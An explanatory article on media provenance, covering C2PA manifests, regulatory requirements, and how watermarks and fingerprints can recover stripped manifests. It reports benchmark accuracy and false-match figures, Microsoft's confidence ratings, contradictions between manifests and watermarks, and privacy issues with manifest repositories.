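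IPTC (2026) concludes that only C2PA meets the code's description of signed metadata, though the code doesn't name it. If so, Meta can't satisfy the code with the unsigned XMP field that Indicator and IPTC found in March. It would have to add a C2PA manifest, and LinkedIn could then recognise Meta's pictures.

Signatories must adopt established standards for metadata from the start. Watermarks have no such standard yet, and each company's detector generally reads only that company's watermarks. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors. They can use a common way of sending queries, a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use, a shared detection service, or a comparable method.

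Signatories must also try to preserve existing metadata when someone puts a marked file into their AI system. The code only encourages them to preserve it on any social platform or search engine they run. It doesn't require platforms to read every kind of record, and it doesn't specify a version of C2PA. Google and Pinterest could therefore both follow the European rules even if Pinterest couldn't read Google's manifests. California's law puts more pressure on large platforms by requiring them to detect provenance data.

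## Finding a lost record again with watermarks and fingerprints

If a platform has deleted a picture's manifest, viewers may still be able to recover a stored copy of the manifest through a soft binding, which can be a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to the pixels to carry an identifier. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the picture without altering it, and a small change to the picture changes the code only slightly.

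### From a bare copy back to the manifest

C2PA has published a specification for the lookup. For the generated picture of the flooded street, recovery could work as follows.

1. The generator embeds a watermark with an identifier in the pixels, or computes a fingerprint of the finished picture.
2. It writes the identifier or fingerprint into the manifest, along with the name of the algorithm, and signs the manifest. One copy goes into the file and another into a manifest repository, which is an online store of manifests.
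3. A platform re-encodes the picture and drops the manifest.
4. A viewer's browser reads the watermark from the platform's copy, or computes the fingerprint again.
5. The browser sends the result to the repository with the algorithm's name. The repository returns a list of matching manifests, and the browser downloads the one it wants.
6. The browser checks the manifest's signature and whether the manifest belongs to this picture.

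The last check is difficult because the hard binding no longer matches after re-encoding. A valid signature shows that the manifest is genuine, but someone could have moved the watermark from one picture to another. C2PA suggests also storing a fingerprint in the manifest, so software can compare it with the copy's fingerprint.

The same method can recover a record after a file passes through software that doesn't support C2PA. In one of C2PA's examples, a company watermarks a freelancer's photo when it arrives and keeps the manifest in an internal repository. Older production software then strips the file's metadata. At the end, a newer program reads the watermark, retrieves the manifest and lists it as an ingredient in a new one. Broadcasters could use this method where parts of their own production systems don't support C2PA.

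### What each method can and can't do

A watermark has to be in the picture before anyone publishes it, so it can't help with the millions of photographs already in archives or with copies that went out before the owner started watermarking. Its advantage is that it carries an identifier that can point directly to one manifest.

A fingerprint requires no change to the picture, so an agency can register its whole archive. A simple fingerprinting program shrinks the picture to a small grey square, measures the coarse variations in brightness, and records whether each is above or below the median. Meta's fingerprint, PDQ, has 256 bits. To compare two pictures, the program counts the bits that differ and reports a match if the number is below a set limit. Newer methods use a neural network to turn each picture into a list of several hundred numbers and measure how similar two lists are.

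Different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so the repository may return the wrong manifest. Allowing a looser match between fingerprints finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

### A list of 53 algorithms

NIST noted in 2024 that C2PA named no supported schemes for watermarks or fingerprints. C2PA now has an official list, with its oldest entries dated May 2024. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports that the list contained 53 algorithms on 16 September 2026, 44 for watermarks and 9 for fingerprints. At least 19 of the 53 were added in 2026.

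The list gives every algorithm a standard name but doesn't provide a detector for each one, and many of the algorithms are proprietary. To recover every lost manifest, a browser would need dozens of detectors and would have to try them all, because nothing in a picture without a manifest indicates which watermark it carries. Fingerprints have a similar problem, since a browser must compute the same kind of code that the repository stores. Most entries also lack the address of a lookup service, so software that reads an identifier may have no way to determine where to send it.

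Running more detectors also produces more false alarms. More than 20 of the listed watermarks work on images. If a browser ran 20 detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked images, and their errors were independent, about 18% of unmarked images would set off at least one detector.

C2PA's lookup specification describes a directory that software could use to find the repository holding the manifest for a given watermark. Somebody would have to run it, and companies would have to register with it. The European code's February 2027 deadline for connecting detectors may push the large AI companies towards something similar, but it doesn't cover everyone on the list.

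### How often fingerprints find the right picture

In October 2026, Kazempourradi and two colleagues published a benchmark of watermarking and fingerprinting methods. All three work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software but made none of the methods tested. They published their scripts and results for others to check. They tested only methods that anyone can download, which excludes commercial systems such as Digimarc's.

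For the main image test, the researchers built a registry of 98,985 product photographs from Amazon. They altered 2,000 of them in 35 ways, including recompression, cropping, rotation and pasting into another picture, and searched the registry for each altered version. They also searched for unregistered pictures, using half to set each fingerprint's limit for a match, allowing one false match per ten million comparisons, and the other half to check that limit. A search succeeded only if the top result was the right picture and met the limit.

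The best fingerprint, a neural network that had won a copy-detection contest, found 75.5% of the altered images, but its training data was licensed only for non-commercial research. The best fingerprint with a permissive licence, a version of the general-purpose image model DINOv2, found 65.0%. PDQ found 49.5%. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), the only open standard among the nine fingerprints on C2PA's list, found 42.7% at its default length.

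These figures are averages over 35 alterations, so they don't predict how many pictures a repository would recover in practice. Nearly every fingerprint worked well after compression and resizing, the changes platforms mostly make. Cropped pictures were much harder to match. When the researchers kept the middle 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the right picture first, while the smaller version of DINOv2 did so 91% of the time. When they placed the picture inside a larger screenshot, even the best method ranked the right picture first only 18% of the time.

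### Why a larger repository makes more mistakes

The number of false matches to expect when someone looks up an unregistered picture is a simple product:

expected false matches = number of registered items × false-match rate per comparison

With 98,985 items and a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, about one in a hundred searches for unregistered pictures would be expected to return a false match. The measured results were close to this. The smaller DINOv2 model returned false matches in 180 of 26,820 such searches, or 0.7%.

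At the same rate, a billion items would produce 100 false matches for every unregistered picture. A billion is a realistic number, since TikTok alone has labeled more AI-generated items than that. Getting back to 0.01 false matches per picture would require a rate of one in 100 billion. The benchmark could not measure rates anywhere near that low, and stricter limits also miss more altered copies.

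Near-copies make the problem worse. Amazon's catalogue includes the same artwork on different phone cases, and the researchers removed such pairs before the main test. With the pairs left in, the limit had to be so strict that every fingerprint found less than a quarter of the altered pictures. A second program that compared the pictures' details didn't help much, because near-copies share those too. A repository of news pictures could have similar trouble with several versions of one handout photo. It could group the versions under one entry, but then a match would lead to several possible manifests, and somebody would have to choose among them.

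### False alarms from watermarks

Watermark detectors can also report a watermark in images that have none. The benchmark included four versions of TrustMark, a watermark from Adobe. The researchers ran each detector on 85 unmarked images, both unaltered and after three mild alterations. Depending on the version, the TrustMark detector reported a watermark at least once for 5.9% to 15.3% of the images.

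TrustMark's error correction can make its decoder find an identifier in an unmarked picture. TrustMark stores each identifier in a 100-bit codeword with spare bits for repairing damage, and the decoder accepts any bits that are close enough to a valid codeword. An unmarked picture produces more or less random bits, which are sometimes close enough by chance.

A program that already expects a particular identifier, for instance because a fingerprint search suggested a manifest, can avoid this by checking whether at least 74 of the 100 bits match that identifier's codeword. Random bits would pass less than once in a million attempts, and none of the unmarked images passed.

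A viewer with only a bare copy doesn't know which identifier its watermark should contain, but most false alarms can be caught by looking up the detected identifier in the repository. The version of TrustMark in the benchmark has 61-bit identifiers, which allow over two billion billion values, so even with a billion registered pictures, a random identifier would almost never belong to one of them. False alarms are therefore most harmful when software treats any watermark as a sign of AI without looking it up. Shorter identifiers provide less protection. AudioSeal, a watermark for sound, has only 16 bits, so a repository with more than 65,536 recordings would have to give some of them the same identifier.

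### Using both methods

Kazempourradi and colleagues then watermarked the registered files, altered them, and tried to recover them by each method.

| Medium | Watermark succeeded | Fingerprint succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (TrustMark, DINOv2) | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video (Video Seal, ISCC) | 92% | 62% | 92% |

The gain for images is modest. Together the two methods covered 69% of the copies, rather than the 85% or so expected if they failed independently, because both failed on large crops, strong rotations and screenshots. C2PA's lookup specification gives an example of a watermark persisting through a screenshot, which seems optimistic if the screenshot also shows the app around the picture.

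The video result is weaker than it looks because the researchers checked each copy against the identifier they expected. They didn't show that someone who doesn't know the identifier could use the watermark to pick out one video from the whole registry.

Watermarking can also interfere with fingerprinting. After watermarking, 62.0% of the images had an ISCC fingerprint too different from the original's to count as a match, compared with only 0.3% for PDQ. ISCC trims plain borders before it computes the fingerprint, and the researchers think that a faint watermark in a white background changes where it trims. If so, the effect may be smaller for news photographs, which rarely have white backgrounds. The solution is to add the watermark first and then register the fingerprint of the version that will be published.

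Someone determined can remove or forge either kind of soft binding, so a recovered manifest is a lead to check rather than proof.

### Microsoft's case for manifests plus watermarks

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (January 2026), from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, recommends that AI companies combine signed manifests with watermarks so that people can find a lost manifest again.

A watermark isn't enough by itself. In one of the report's examples, someone uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail in a genuine photograph they want to discredit, and the tool correctly adds a watermark. A program that reads only the watermark may then call the whole photograph AI-generated. Retrieving the manifest lets a program show the original and mark the small area that changed.

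Microsoft examined 60 combinations of results from checking a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. It has high confidence in the 20 where either the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash. Microsoft suggests that public checking tools consider showing only these results and leave the others to investigators.

This standard is so strict that a manifest recovered from most social media copies would get a low rating, because re-encoding changes the hash. The public would then see no record in the cases where recovery is most useful. Microsoft's reason is that a watermark can survive an edit that changes what the picture means, such as a swapped face. That is a good reason not to present the copy as verified, but a viewer could still benefit from a message that the picture seems to come from a certain AI generator and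 has changed since.

Microsoft considers fingerprints useful only for manual investigation, because of false matches and the cost of large databases. Even when a fingerprint leads to a manifest whose hash matches the file, Microsoft gives the result its lowest confidence rating. It gives the same match its highest rating if a watermark led to the manifest. This difference is hard to justify, because a matching hash shows that the file is an exact copy however the program found the manifest.

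### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A picture can have a valid manifest and a readable watermark that contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, from March 2026, demonstrates this with 500 AI-generated images. The researchers watermarked each image as AI-generated, then signed a manifest for it that listed only an edit in a photo program and left out the Digital Source Type. Every manifest passed the signature check, and every watermark was still readable.

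When the researchers submitted one of the images to the public Content Credentials checking site, the site showed an edited picture, with no mention of AI. It displayed a warning that the signer was unrecognised, but only because the researchers had made their own certificate.

This can also happen without intent to deceive. Suppose the flooded street picture loses its manifest on a platform, and someone saves it, brightens it in an editing program and exports it with a new manifest. The program may have no record of the picture's origin, and C2PA doesn't require it to check for a watermark before signing. The researchers suggest that C2PA could add this requirement.

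They also propose that checking programs read both signals and flag any picture that has an AI watermark but a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. Their version classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including recompressed and slightly cropped ones. But a perfect score isn't surprising, because they used a single watermark and controlled both the signing and the detection. A real checking program would need the right detector for each picture, which brings back the problem of the long list.

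The rule also works only if the watermark is a sign of AI. In C2PA's example of recovery, a photojournalist watermarks a genuine photo so that its manifest can be found later. The AI images in the March experiment had a watermark called Pixel Seal, but C2PA's list includes a service that uses Pixel Seal as a soft binding for images of any kind, not just AI-generated ones. A program that treated every Pixel Seal watermark as proof of AI would therefore mislabel genuine photos that carried one. The program needs to check what the watermark's identifier refers to before it reports a contradiction.

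### Who runs the repositories and what they learn

C2PA expects news organisations and the companies that sell watermarks or editing tools to run repositories, and a company can also keep one for internal use. There is no single place to search, and Microsoft says it is an open question whether the repositories should be centralised or decentralised.

The operator decides who may search. C2PA's specification provides for permissions to search for and download a manifest. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a working example in which a developer's program reads the TrustMark identifier from a picture, sends it to Adobe with an access key, and gets back the address of the manifest.

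The program also sends Adobe the picture itself so Adobe can compare fingerprints. This may be fine for a picture already public, but a journalist with an unpublished photograph from a source might not want to upload it to a software company. C2PA also allows a query that contains only the identifier or fingerprint. This reveals less, though the operator can still learn that somebody has a copy of a particular picture and is checking it. If browsers sent such queries automatically, operators could learn a lot about what people look at.

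Fingerprints can reveal information about a picture, because anyone who reads a manifest can see the fingerprint in it. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct small thumbnails from fingerprints. Many of the thumbnails showed the picture's colours, layout and type of object, and in up to 1.9% of cases a thumbnail was good enough to pick out the original from 5,000 images. They recommend keeping the full fingerprints on the server and publishing only identifiers that are meaningless without a secret key.

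A repository can also restore information that a platform deleted to protect someone. If the stored manifest contains a photographer's name and location, anyone with access to the repository can use the watermark in a stripped copy to look them up. The photographer would have to redact those details before the manifest is stored, because removing them from the published file would not be enough.
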